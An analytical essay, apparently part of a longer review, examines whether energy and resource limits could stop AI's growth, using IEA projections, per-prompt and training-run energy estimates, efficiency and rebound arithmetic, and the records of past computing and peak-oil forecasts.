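The vulnerability that Tainter's theory describes is a greater threat to AI. An industry with thousands of specialised suppliers may have little slack when something goes wrong. But the theory provides no way to measure that slack, and Tainter admitted that it was hard to know whether industrial society had reached the point of declining returns.

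Tainter's theory also gives a reason to think AI would outlast much else. He thought no modern country could safely choose a simpler way of life, because its rivals would then dominate it. Governments that see AI as a source of military or economic power would have the same reason to keep paying for it in hard times, even while they cut other things. Tainter also doubted that research could save complex societies because, in Butterick's summary, better software makes an army or a court system cheaper to run but cannot replace it. If AI took over much of the administrative work, that could weaken his objection, and the theory would then predict a later collapse.

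### The arithmetic of exponential growth

Suppose data centres use D units of electricity a year and their use grows by a fraction g each year. After t years they use D(1 + g)^t. They reach K times the starting level when (1 + g)^t = K, and taking logarithms of both sides gives

t = ln K / ln(1 + g).

At 1.5% of the world's electricity, data centres would have to grow by a factor of 1/0.015, or about 67, to use as much as the whole world did in 2024. Their demand rose by 17% in 2025, according to IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. At that pace,

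t = ln 67 / ln 1.17 = 4.20 / 0.157 ≈ 27 years,

which means around 2051. A larger supply would not postpone the date by much. If the world had ten times as much electricity, data centres would need less than 15 more years to use all of it. The same holds for minerals. Scientific American's article calculates that a stock of lithium that would last 30 years under 10% annual growth would last only 44 years if it were four times as large.

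The growth rate matters more. At 12% a year, the average for data centres in the five years to 2024, the 27 years become 37. A date calculated this way is reliable only if growth stays constant for decades.

The calculation proves that growth of 17% a year has to slow down, but not that it will slow before AI reaches any particular ability. At this pace, data centres would pass 10% of today's electricity supply after about 12 years. Whether AI will have transformed the economy by then depends on what developers can do with a given amount of power, which has been changing much faster than the supply.

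Today's growth doesn't show where the limit is. In the logistic curve, the standard model of growth towards a limit, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the limit already used. Something at 1% of its limit grows at 99% of its original rate, and at 10% it still grows at 90% of that rate. Early on, the curves for a low limit and a high one therefore look almost the same.

Hard drives, for example, kept improving, but more slowly, after the exponential trend that engineers had relied on broke. In a comment on the blog post *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), Matt Klusas of West Ox Advisors notes that the amount of data a given area of disk can hold grew by about 39% a year through the 2000s, but by only 7.6% a year from 2009 to 2018.

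### A boiling planet in 67 years

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, a 2026 paper by Robert Nachtrieb and Steven Smith, takes this arithmetic to its extreme. They support their algebra with a system dynamics simulation, a computer model of how quantities such as energy demand and resources affect one another over time. *The Kelvin Limit* lists the five limits they identify, starting with the exhaustion of non-renewable resources. Once people used the Sun's entire output, further growth would require colonising other star systems, and the speed of light would limit how fast they could spread. Nachtrieb and Smith also project that AI will use as much electricity as the rest of the world combined by about 2050. They start from AI using 1.5% of world electricity, but that is the IEA's figure for all data centres.

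The blog post takes its name from a limit set by heat. All the energy people use ends up as heat, which the Earth must radiate into space. Energy from fossil fuels or nuclear fusion adds to the heat the planet already receives from the Sun, so the surface warms until it radiates the extra heat away. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that, with growth of 15% a year, the surface would reach 100°C in 67 years. A world running only on renewable energy would reach its own limit slightly sooner, because it would run out of sunlight.

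Growth of 15% a year for 67 years multiplies energy use more than ten thousand times, so the result has no bearing on what companies can build in the 2030s. It also seems to assume that the world's energy use grows as fast as AI's. Data centres used about 1.5 exajoules in 2024, while the Earth absorbs nearly four million exajoules of sunlight a year. If only data centres' energy use grew at 15% a year, it would take roughly a century to boil the oceans. Data centres are currently such a small part of electricity demand that 17% growth in their use adds only about a quarter of a percentage point to growth in total demand.

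Better estimates of the remaining coal or uranium would not change the paper's main conclusion. It is a sound objection to anyone who expects AI's energy use to grow at today's pace for a century, but few forecasts of transformative AI depend on such prolonged growth.

### Overshoot and collapse

Growth can also end in decline if it damages what it depends on. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe this possibility with causal loop diagrams, which use arrows to show how one quantity raises or lowers another. In their "limits to growth" pattern, investment improves AI models and better models attract more investment, until some barrier slows the cycle and the system levels off. The "overshoot and collapse" pattern adds an arrow to show that the growing activity also erodes the capacity that supports it. For example, a herd that eats grass faster than it regrows ends up smaller than one that stops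 growing in time.

They suggest two ways this could happen with AI. Machine-written text could spoil the data that developers need for training, a worry Heinberg also raised. Or data centres could damage the climate, fresh water and air so badly that they undermine the ecosystems people rely on. They also argue that companies respond to energy shortages by building more power plants, which makes them dependent on still more energy and distracts them from making do with smaller models.

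The diagrams contain no quantities or dates, so they cannot show whether AI would level off or collapse, or when. Bhardwaj and colleagues write that environmental damage does not currently affect AI's growth, because nobody holds the companies accountable for it. If so, AI could harm ecosystems for a long time without slowing down, and people outside the companies would suffer first. Ecosystem damage would make AI collapse only if something connected the two, such as droughts that shut down power plants or governments that started charging companies for the damage.

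A follow-up paper, *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model* (2025), begins to quantify the argument. It adds variables for AI, such as the growth of data centres and its effect on pollution, to World3, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*. The model's results changed in the direction the researchers expected. This shows that World3 can represent AI's effects, but it is not a forecast of them.

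### Who gets the energy when there is less of it

The main reply to all of these arguments is that, where markets set the price, a shrinking supply goes first to those who can pay the most, and AI companies can pay a great deal. Spencer and Singh report that five technology companies together invested more than $400 billion in 2025, more than the world invested in oil and gas production.

Electricity is also a small part of what AI costs. The IEA puts the capital cost of an AI data centre at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt of capacity. Take the middle of that range, and assume that the equipment lasts five years, runs all the time and pays $0.08 per kilowatt-hour:

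- Capital: $45,000 / 5 = $9,000 a year.
- Electricity: 8,760 hours × $0.08 ≈ $700 a year.

Electricity is about 7% of the yearly total of $9,700, so doubling its price would raise the total by about 7%. The same increase would raise costs by a third at a factory that spends a third of its budget on electricity, and the factory would probably cut back long before the data centre did. The price would have to rise about fifteenfold, to $1.19 per kilowatt-hour, to double the data centre's costs.

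The example leaves out interest, staff and repairs, and it assumes the building wears out as fast as the chips. If everything lasted ten years, electricity would be about 13% of the total, and the conclusion would be much the same.

Supporters of the limits argument can answer that a general decline would affect more than the price of electricity. In the example, capital makes up 93% of the cost, so an 8% rise in the price of equipment would add about as much to the total as a doubling of the price of electricity. Chips come from factories that need metals, gases, chemicals and shipping, and a society short of energy might struggle to supply any of these. The collapse writers' strongest argument is therefore about chips, although they write more about electricity.

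Finance could fail as well. Spencer and Singh note that data-centre investment has outgrown what the companies can pay for themselves, so it depends on lenders and market sentiment. If a company borrowed the full $45,000 and repaid it in equal instalments over five years, a rise in the interest rate from 5% to 10% would add nearly $1,500 to its annual costs, about twice what a doubling of the electricity price would add. A long recession would also leave many of the AI companies' customers with less to spend.

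Markets do not always decide who gets electricity. Communities already push back against data centres, partly over electricity bills. In a severe shortage, a government could ration power and put homes and hospitals first, however much the AI companies offered. It could also decide that AI data centres were essential and protect their power supply.

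## Measurements of the energy that AI tasks and training runs use

How much AI a rationed supply of electricity could support depends on how much each task uses. In August 2025 Google published a measurement from the machines that serve its Gemini chatbot. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, recorded the electricity flowing through the machines' power supplies and divided it by the number of prompts. The median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), about as much as a television uses in nine seconds:

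- 0.14 Wh for the AI accelerators
- 0.06 Wh for the ordinary processors and memory in the host servers
- 0.02 Wh for idle machines, which Google keeps ready for surges and breakdowns
- 0.02 Wh for cooling, power conversion and other overhead

The estimate for the same prompt falls to 0.10 Wh if it includes only the accelerators in the most efficient tenth of data centres. Many earlier studies had roughly this scope. Even the larger figure excludes the energy used by training, the internet connection and the user's own device.

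### Why published figures differ

Measured energy use depends as much on batching, which means processing several requests together, as on what researchers count. A chip has to read the model from memory to produce each piece of an answer, and one reading can serve many users. Some benchmarks give the chip a single request at a time, which wastes most of this work. Elsworth and colleagues point to two benchmarks of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B whose results differ sixfold.

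In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025), Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft simulated large models on busy servers and got a median of 0.31 Wh per query. They conclude that estimates which ignore batching and similar techniques are 4 to 20 times too high. Journalists still repeat one of these estimates, a 2023 figure of about 3 Wh per ChatGPT request.

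The better estimates of the energy used for ordinary chat now agree. Bahi (2026) adjusts the 134 published estimates in the *TokWatt* database to count the same equipment and arrives at 0.34 Wh for a short answer. Five independent estimates for the main chat systems fall within a factor of 1.8 of one another. Epoch AI also got about 0.3 Wh, and unlike Google and Microsoft, which benefit from low figures, it sells no chatbot. Ostrovsky's more recent figure of 0.6 Wh includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

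Companies have disclosed little since. Bahi, writing in October 2026, names only Google, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral as having published their own figures, all in 2025. OpenAI's chief executive gave the company's figure, 0.34 Wh for an average query, in a blog post without explaining how it was obtained.

Google's median also doesn't reflect how much energy the heaviest prompts use. Elsworth and colleagues chose it because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy and would distort the average. The median is reasonable for describing a typical prompt, but total consumption is the average multiplied by the number of prompts, so using the median instead underestimates the total.

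### From chat answers to agents

Energy per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but the IEA finds that video, reasoning and agent tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query. Bahi's estimates show how wide the range is. The last column converts them to average power, at 1 GW for a billion people who each use 24 Wh a day.

| Task | Energy (Wh) | Multiple of a short chat answer | Average power if a billion people did one a day |
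|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 1 | 0.014 GW |
| One image | 1.2 | 4 | 0.05 GW |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 14 | 0.2 GW |
| Short video clip | 124 | 365 | 5.2 GW |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 | 440 | 6.3 GW |

If a billion people each gave agents ten such tasks a day, the agents would draw about 63 GW on average, or nearly 550 TWh a year, more than all the world's data centres used in 2025. Chat could not realistically use that much energy at today's efficiency, because each of those people would have to ask more than 4,000 questions a day.

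A typical reasoning answer uses about 14 times as much energy as a chat answer, well short of hundreds of times as much. The IEA's larger multiples apply to harder cases. Counting only the GPUs, Spencer and Singh put a medium-sized model's text answer at 0.05 Wh and a reasoning agent's task at 50 Wh. This thousandfold difference comes from benchmark conditions rather than a commercial service.

The figures for agents are much less certain than those for chat. Bahi's 150 Wh comes from counting tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes, and multiplying by an assumed energy for each. Agents repeatedly re-read their own earlier work, and *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) found that this made up 94.8% of coding agents' tokens. The system stores most of the results of the first reading, so a re-read token needs much less computation than a new one. An estimate that treated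 them alike would be far too high.

Measuring only the GPUs, by contrast, underestimates energy use. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) describes a test in which an agent worked through 50 programming tasks on a server with two GPUs. The server drew 1,406 watts on average, and the GPUs accounted for 56% of that. Besides generating text, agents run programs and search files, which keeps the CPUs busy.

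Energy per task also doesn't show where most of AI's electricity goes. In *How much electricity does AI consume?*, Ritchie cites an IEA calculation that ten billion text queries a day, at a generous 1 Wh each, would use 3.65 TWh a year, or about 2% of what AI-focused data centres used in 2025. Ritchie suspects that much of the rest goes to AI that people don't deliberately call on, such as search summaries, advertising and content moderation, but companies publish no breakdown. The total is more reliable, because the IEA estimates it from server shipments and the power the servers draw, but nobody outside the companies can tell which uses would have to stop in a shortage.

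### The energy of a training run

The best public estimate for a complete frontier training run is still the one for Grok 4, from 2025. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million hours of work by H100s, Nvidia chips rated at 0.7 kilowatts each. The other equipment in the data centre roughly doubles the power, cooling and power losses add a fifth, and the whole system runs at about three-quarters of its peak:

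246 million hours × 0.7 kW × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 ≈ 310 GWh.

The number of chip-hours comes from xAI's vague public statements, so the result could be well off.

Making a tonne of aluminium takes about 14 megawatt-hours of electricity, so a large smelter that makes 500,000 tonnes a year uses about 7 TWh. The whole Grok 4 training run used as much electricity as that smelter uses in 16 days. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a report by Epoch AI and the electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, puts the run's peak power at around 150 megawatts (MW), while the smelter draws about 800 MW continuously. Training GPT-4, which was released two years before Grok 4, needed 22 MW.

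The final training run used less than a quarter of research and development computing at the three developers in a chart that Ostrovsky reproduces. If that was also true of xAI, developing Grok 4 took more than 1.2 TWh, or at least two months of the smelter's consumption.

In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known. Other runs may have been larger, because many developers no longer disclose enough for an estimate. The biggest sites can now support a training run that draws a steady 1 GW for 100 days, which would use 2.4 TWh.

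EPRI forecasts the power of future runs from three trends. Training compute grows about 4.2-fold a year. Chips do about 1.4 times as much work per unit of energy each year, and runs last perhaps 1.15 times as long, which spreads the work out. Power therefore grows by

4.2 / (1.4 × 1.15) ≈ 2.6 times a year.

On this basis, and allowing for uncertainty in each trend, Epoch AI expects the largest runs to draw 4 to 16 GW by 2030, the same as 5 to 20 of those smelters. It did not check in detail whether anyone could supply that much power.

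Longer training runs need less power but not less energy, and the energy per run grows threefold a year (4.2 / 1.4). Five years at that rate would turn Grok 4's 310 GWh into about 75 TWh for a single run. That is about a sixth of what all data centres used in 2025, so the trend probably has to slow within a few years of 2030, because of cost if not energy. That would support the claim that AI cannot keep growing at its present rate.

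### Where the efficiency gains come from

The median prompt to Google's AI used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than a year earlier. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a 23-fold reduction to better models and a 1.4-fold reduction to keeping machines busier. Part of the fall may come from a switch to smaller models, because the median depends on which model answers the typical prompt.

Better algorithms reduce the computation a model needs for each answer. In a "mixture of experts", only a small part of the model is active at a time, which Elsworth and colleagues say can cut computation by a factor of 10 to 100. In another technique, a small model drafts several words and the large model checks them together instead of producing them one by one. Developers also use large models to train smaller ones that do nearly as well on many tasks. Similar progress has reduced the computation needed to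 train a model to a given level of ability.

Lower-precision arithmetic stores each number in fewer bits, so the chip moves less data and does simpler calculations. Oviedo and colleagues assume that going from 16 bits to 8 lets a server produce 1.7 times as many tokens. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) found that 4-bit models generally used less energy per token, but sometimes needed so many more tokens that they used up to 3.5 times as much energy per completed task.

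Chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so a tenfold improvement from chips alone would take nearly seven years. Most of the tenfold fall in energy per task that the IEA reports for a single year must therefore come from software and smaller models.

Some of these gains can happen only once. Cooling and other overhead now add 9% to the energy Google's computers use, so eliminating them would save less than a tenth. In training, companies typically get 30–40% of a chip's theoretical computing power, according to EPRI, so perfect use would improve that by a factor of about 2.5 to 3.3. Oviedo and colleagues expect techniques already in use or close to it to reduce energy per query by a factor of 8 to 20, which is about a year of progress at the recent pace of tenfold a year. Keeping up that pace for a decade would require many techniques that haven't been invented yet.

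### The rebound effect

The main objection to relying on efficiency is the rebound effect, in which new uses can use up the energy saved. In an example from Oviedo and colleagues, serving a billion ordinary queries a day takes 0.7 GWh. If a tenth of them become long reasoning queries, the total rises to 1.7 GWh, and a full set of efficiency improvements only brings it back to 0.8 GWh.

Recent growth allows a rough estimate for AI as a whole. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (November 2026) puts the growth in capacity to run agents at 4.6 times in a year, counting chips sold up to mid-2026. The IEA says that electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. Dividing one by the other gives

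4.6 / 1.5 ≈ 3,

or roughly three times as much agent work per unit of electricity.

The two periods overlap by only about six months, and Epoch AI counts a chip towards capacity once it is sold, even if it has no power yet. This mismatch may partly explain why Epoch AI estimates that general computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the same year, when 50% more electricity and 40% better chips would account for only about 2.1-fold growth. The true gain in agent work per unit of electricity may therefore be closer to 2.5-fold. The estimate also leaves out better models, which can finish a task with less computing.

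Taken at face value, a threefold gain would have cut electricity use by two-thirds if demand for AI had not grown. Instead, use rose by half. Economists measure rebound as the share of the expected saving that extra use cancels. Here the expected saving was 67 percentage points and the extra use was 67 + 50 = 117 percentage points, so the rebound was about 175%. A rebound above 100% means that efficiency has increased total consumption, as the economist William Stanley Jevons described for coal in 1865.

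That figure would be right only if efficiency had caused all of the growth, which it cannot have. AI models also became much more capable, and companies built data centres in the hope of future customers. The IEA reports that the major developers tripled their users in a year and increased their revenue fivefold. Some of that growth would have happened even if each task had used as much energy as before. Separating the causes would require knowing how much AI people would have bought at the old price, and no one has measured that for AI as a whole.

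The objection is therefore sound as a forecast of demand, but it is less useful for predicting what would happen in a shortage. If the gain in work per unit of electricity is threefold, a company that lost half its electricity over a year but replaced all its chips could still do one and a half times as much agent work as before. Epoch AI expects that a shortage of computing capacity would raise the price of the best models and move everyday users to smaller, cheaper ones. Those smaller models would soon match today's best.

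### The Landauer limit and the brain

Physics does set a floor. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least

kT ln 2

of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At a room temperature of 300 K, this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Today's chips use far more energy than the theoretical minimum for erasing information. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ calculations a second on 16-bit numbers while drawing 700 watts, so each calculation uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. That is about 240 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. A calculation erases many bits, but even if it erased a thousand, the chip would use more than 200,000 times the minimum for erasing them. Experimental "reversible" computers avoid erasing information and could in principle use less than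 the theoretical minimum.

Engineers will run into practical limits long before that. A transistor needs enough voltage to work reliably, and moving data along wires also takes energy. EPRI cites an estimate that processors of the current kind could become 50 to 1,000 times more efficient, with a middle value of 200. At 40% a year, a 200-fold improvement would take about 16 years. Computing efficiency doubled about every 1.6 years from 1950 to 2000, but has doubled only every 2.6 years since then.

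The human brain runs on about 20 watts, less than many light bulbs use, so the laws of physics do not require human-level intelligence to consume as much power as a power station produces. However, factories cannot simply copy the brain's design. The brain grows rather than being assembled, keeps memory and processing in the same place, and uses slow signals that suit cells better than silicon. Engineers might take decades to match its efficiency, or might never do so.

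AI may not have to match the brain's energy efficiency. The 150 Wh that Bahi gives for an agent's task would run a brain for seven and a half hours. That is about as much energy as a programmer's brain would use if the task took a full working day, and 15 times as much if it took half an hour. The gap is far larger for training. Grok 4's final run used as much energy as about 88,000 brains use in their first 20 years, assuming a constant 20 watts each. But a developer can copy a trained model at almost no cost, while every person has to learn from the beginning.

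A server with eight H100s draws about 12 kilowatts, including its share of the cluster's other equipment, which is the same as 600 human brains. A 1 GW site could run about 83,000 of these servers, each handling many requests at once. Stiefel and Coggan argue against superintelligence on energy grounds. To show that energy rules it out, they would need to show how many servers it would take, and nobody knows how to calculate that for a system that does not yet exist.

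## Electricity statistics and the record of past forecasts

Data centres' current electricity use is much easier to estimate. The IEA estimates that they used 485 TWh in 2025, up 17% from the year before, and that total electricity demand grew by 3%. The agency usually gives their share of world electricity as about 1.5%. The share is 1.7% if calculated from the world total of 28,600 TWh in Changemakr's *Global electricity demand set to accelerate through 2027*, a summary of an IEA update.

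Most of that electricity does not go to AI. The IEA expects "AI-focused" data centres, those with large numbers of AI accelerators, to triple their consumption to about 465 TWh by 2030. Working backwards,

465 / 3 = 155 TWh in 2025, and 155 / 28,600 ≈ 0.5%

of the world's electricity. People also burn a great deal of fuel directly in vehicles, boilers and furnaces. The IEA equates 13 exajoules with 3% of the energy that final users consume, which implies a total of about 430 exajoules. AI's 155 TWh is 0.56 exajoules, or roughly 0.13%.

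| | 2025 (TWh) | Share of world electricity | 2030 projection (TWh) | Share of world electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-focused data centres | 155 | 0.5% | 465 | 1.4% |
| All data centres | 485 | 1.7% | 950 | 2.8% |
| World | 28,600 | 100% | 33,600 | 100% |

The 2030 world total comes from Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*, which reports on an earlier IEA forecast. That forecast put world consumption in 2025 at 28,200 TWh, 400 TWh below the later figure. The IEA's revision to a single year's total was more than twice the electricity that AI-focused data centres used.

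The half a percent is approximate because ordinary data centres also run some AI. If a tenth of their 330 TWh went to AI, AI's share would be nearly 0.7%. Electricity use at AI-focused sites grew by 50% in 2025, or about 52 TWh, which was three-quarters of the growth across all data centres. But world electricity use grew by more than 800 TWh, mostly for factories, appliances, air conditioning and electric vehicles.

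AI could also raise energy use indirectly, by making the economy grow faster. The IEA estimates that this would add 1–4% to world energy demand in 2035. The upper end of that range is several times what data centres would use. The IEA also thinks AI could save about 3% of energy by then, for example by running factories more efficiently, if companies adopt it widely enough.

### Virginia, Ireland and Texas

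Data centres cluster, so on a few grids they use a far larger share of the electricity than average. EPRI estimated that they used about 26% of Virginia's electricity in 2023. Ireland's statistics office put their share there at 22% in 2024, up from 5% in 2015. The IEA expects the United States and China to account for nearly 80% of the growth in data centres' electricity use to 2030. By then, it projects, American data centres will use more than 1,200 kilowatt-hours a year per resident, and those in Africa less than two.

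Ireland and Virginia show that a modern grid can work when data centres use a share of its electricity 13 to 15 times the world average. If data centres used Virginia's share worldwide, they would need about 7,400 TWh a year. The two examples don't prove that the world could supply this much, because both places import electricity from their neighbours, which the world as a whole cannot do. Ireland's grid operator also largely stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin, so the local grid limited growth even though world supply was ample.

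EPRI estimates that data centres used less than 5% of Texas's electricity in 2023. By January 2026, large customers, most of them data centres, had asked to connect more than 230 GW, nearly three times the Texas grid's record demand. Developers often apply in several places for one project, and Spencer and Singh warn that only a limited and uncertain share of the requests will lead to anything. A forecast that counted every request as future demand would show the state running out of power within a few years.

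### How the IEA makes its projections

The IEA starts from servers instead. Its main input is the computer industry's own projection of how many servers manufacturers will ship over the next five years, which already allows for shortages of parts. It adds the new machines to those already running, removes the ones that operators retire, and estimates how much electricity the remaining stock uses. In simplified form,

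electricity per year = rated power of the servers × average load × overhead × 8,760 hours.

In the central projection, manufacturers ship about 20 GW of AI servers a year by 2030. Suppose these run at half their rated power on average, and cooling and other overhead add a fifth. One year's shipments would then use

20 GW × 0.5 × 1.2 × 8,760 hours ≈ 105 TWh a year.

If the servers ran at 80% of their rated power, they would use 168 TWh. Average load therefore affects electricity use about as much as the number of servers does, but outsiders know much less about average load.

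Counting servers has a big advantage over counting announced data centres, because a data centre without servers uses hardly any electricity. But the method relies on the expectations of an industry that wants to sell servers, and those expectations reach only about five years ahead. A manufacturer may also ship a server to a site that has no power for it yet.

The central projection already includes a marked slowdown. Tripling in five years means growth of about 25% a year, half the rate of 2025. If AI-focused data centres kept growing at 50%, they would use

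155 × 1.5⁵ ≈ 1,180 TWh

in 2030, or about 3.5% of the world's electricity. Even then, AI would leave more than 96% for everything else, though companies might not be able to make the servers or connect them in time.

The IEA uses four cases because so much is uncertain. The figures for 2035 come from its 2025 report, except the Base Case figure, which is calculated from the Lift-Off Case figure. The Lift-Off Case figure is about 45% higher than the Base Case figure.

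| Case | What it assumes | Data centres in 2035 (TWh) | Share of world electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Faster adoption of AI, stronger supply chains and fewer delays in getting power | over 1,700 | 4.4% |
| Base | Current trends in AI, investment and bottlenecks | about 1,200 | about 3% |
| High Efficiency | The same demand for AI as in the Base Case, with better software, chips and buildings | 970 | 2.6% |
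| Headwinds | Slower adoption, local bottlenecks and tight supply chains | 700 | under 2% |

In the IEA's Headwinds Case, data centre electricity use levels off at about 700 TWh after 2030. This only weakly supports the claim that AI cannot keep growing, because computing would still increase as operators replaced old servers with more efficient ones. In all four IEA cases, data centres use more electricity in 2035 than they do today.

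### What changed during 2026

The IEA's central projection for data centre electricity use in 2030 barely changed between 2025, when it was 945 TWh, and April 2026, when it was 950 TWh. currentclimatedp, who reviewed the 2025 report, writes in the newsletter *The IEA Weighs in* that the only significant change was to the near-term part of the Lift-Off Case, which the IEA scaled back because companies could not build fast enough. Physical constraints therefore made the fastest growth less likely but did not lower the central projection.

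By November the figure was about 1,000 TWh, according to the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, as reported in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026). This may be a small increase or just rounding. *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (Euronews, 2026) links the figure to the Stated Policies Scenario, which projects the effects of policies that governments have adopted or announced.

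Between the 2025 report and the November figure, war in the Middle East disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries much of the world's oil and liquefied gas. Evans (2026) reports in *IEA*, an article for Carbon Brief, that the agency called this the largest energy shock in history and stressed the "profound uncertainty" it had created. The agency also found that the shock was speeding up the switch from burning fuel to using electricity. Changemakr reports a forecast that world electricity demand will still grow by 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027. *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (IEA, 2026) forecasts that US demand will rise by close to 2% in 2026, led by data centres, air conditioning and industry.

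Investors seem to share the view that AI is short of equipment rather than energy. The IEA compared share prices before and after the launch of ChatGPT and found no general gain for energy companies that it could link to AI. The gains it could link to AI went mainly to makers of gas turbines and electrical equipment, along with some nuclear companies and energy start-ups. If investors had expected AI to use up scarce fuel, shares in the companies that own that fuel should have risen too. But investors can be wrong, and they rarely look more than a decade or two ahead.

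### Past forecasts of computing's electricity use

In 1999 the US coal industry predicted that information technology would use half the country's electricity by 2020. The prediction built on the work of Mark Mills, whose report *The Internet Begins with Coal* (1999), written for a group backed by the coal industry, estimated that the internet already used 8% of it. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory concluded that this figure was about eight times too high. The laboratory later estimated that data centres used 1.9% of US electricity in 2018 and 4.4% in 2023. Computers, phones and networks outside data centres added to this, but the total was far below half.

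Mills started from an inflated figure, but the larger mistake was expecting electricity use to grow nearly as fast as computing. Masanet and colleagues (2020) found in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* that computing in the world's data centres rose more than sixfold between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose by only about 6%. Companies had moved work from small, half-idle server rooms to large, efficient data centres.

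After overestimating demand, forecasters underestimated it. In 2016, after several years of flat consumption, the Berkeley laboratory projected that US data centres would use 73 TWh in 2020, hardly more than in 2014. The data centres passed that level by 2018 and used 176 TWh in 2023. Most of the half-idle server rooms had already closed, so closing the rest would save little more electricity, and data centres had added servers for AI that draw much more power.

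In January 2024, the IEA's central estimate was that data centres and cryptocurrency would together use about 800 TWh in 2026. It expected cryptocurrency to use around 160 TWh of that, leaving 640 TWh for data centres. The forecast can look like another large overestimate because news reports quoted it as more than 1,000 TWh for data centres. That figure came from the top of the IEA's range of 620 to 1,050 TWh, which included cryptocurrency. The agency's current data-centre figures leave cryptocurrency out.

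If data centres' electricity use grows by 17% again in 2026, it will reach about 570 TWh. The central estimate would then be about 13% too high, and the top of the range, after subtracting the same 160 TWh, would be more than 50% too high. An error of 13% would be reasonable given how fast AI changed in those years, but the forecast was for only two years ahead. The IEA's 2025 projections have matched the one year of growth since then, though that is too short a test to tell much about 2030.

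The agency has a much worse record on solar power. For more than a decade, its main scenarios showed yearly installations levelling off, but actual installations kept growing. This error matters for the argument from scarcity because it made future energy supplies look smaller than they turned out to be.

### Past forecasts of peak oil

Predictions of peak oil, the moment when oil production reaches its maximum and starts to decline, have one famous success. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that US production would peak between 1965 and 1970. It peaked in 1970 and mostly fell for the next four decades, until shale drilling took it past the old record in 2018. Predictions for the whole world were less accurate. Hubbert expected a peak around 2000. Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère, in *The End of Cheap Oil* (1998), expected conventional oil to start declining before 2010, and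 the geologist Kenneth Deffeyes predicted a peak on Thanksgiving Day 2005. World production of oil and similar liquids rose from about 85 million barrels a day in 2005 to more than 100 million in 2025. Campbell and Laherrère were partly right, because production of conventional crude has barely grown since the mid-2000s, but shale oil, oil sands and liquids from gas wells raised the total.

The Post Carbon Institute, where Heinberg worked, made a similar mistake about shale itself. In *Drill, Baby, Drill* (2013), a report for the institute, David Hughes expected US shale oil to peak in 2017 at 2.3 million barrels a day and fall to 0.7 million by 2025, but production was above 8 million by 2024. Hughes was right that individual wells run down quickly, but drillers learned to get far more oil from each new well and found more places to drill.

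Like the coal industry's forecasters, these forecasters measured a real trend, such as fast-growing computer use or fast-declining wells, but underestimated how much people would change what they were doing. That is a reason to give less weight to new predictions made in the same way, but not to ignore them, because oil is finite and production has to peak eventually, whether from scarcity or falling demand. Hubbert's success also shows that decline can last for decades before a new technology reverses it. During those decades the United States could import oil, which the world as a whole could not do.

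### Predictions that are still open

Several of the forecasts that bear on AI have dates that have not yet arrived:

| Prediction | Date | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| US shale gas production peaks (the firm that Heinberg relies on) | 2027–2030 | Production still rising in 2031 |
| Data centres use 950–1,000 TWh a year (IEA) | 2030 | Actual use far above or below this |
| World oil production begins a long decline (supporters of an "energy descent") | before 2040 | Production still rising in 2040 |
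| World oil production peaks (Nakaya and Matsushima) | around 2041 | A peak many years earlier or later |
| AI uses as much electricity as the rest of the world combined (Nachtrieb and Smith) | about 2050 | A much smaller share by then |

The forecast about shale gas is the first that could affect AI, because the IEA expects gas to supply around 60% of the electricity for large US data centres in 2030, as Kitson reports. The amount of gas involved is fairly small. The IEA projected in 2025 that US data centres would add about 240 TWh to their 2024 consumption by 2030, an increase of 130%, which implies a total of about 425 TWh. Gas would supply 60% of that, or 255 TWh. An efficient gas plant turns about half the energy in its fuel into electricity, so the plants would burn

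255 / 0.5 = 510 TWh of gas a year.

The United States produces gas containing nearly 12,000 TWh of energy a year, so data centres would need a little over 4% of it, or perhaps 6% if many of them used small, less efficient turbines. The country already exports about three times that amount as liquefied gas. If production peaked in 2028 and then fell by 3% a year, annual output would drop by more than the data centres' entire share within two years, so prices would probably rise and some users would have to use less. But there would still be more than enough gas for data centres if their owners could pay for it and pipelines could deliver it.

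The forecasts about world oil matter less, because AI depends on oil mainly for mining and shipping. They also extend so far ahead that a good deal of AI development will probably happen before anyone can test them.

### Projections assume that the economy keeps working

The IEA's cases range from rapid adoption of AI to disappointing sales and tight supply chains, but all of them assume that factories deliver servers, lenders finance data centres and customers pay their bills. Someone who predicts that industrial society will break down is predicting that these assumptions will fail, so the projection of 950 TWh cannot be used to refute that prediction.

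The projections rule out the claim that AI's expected growth would by itself exhaust the world's electricity within a few years. Even in the Lift-Off Case, data centres use 4.4% of the world's electricity in 2035. Writers who predict a collapse therefore have to expect supply to fall for other reasons, such as depletion, war or financial failure, and they need evidence for that from outside these statistics.

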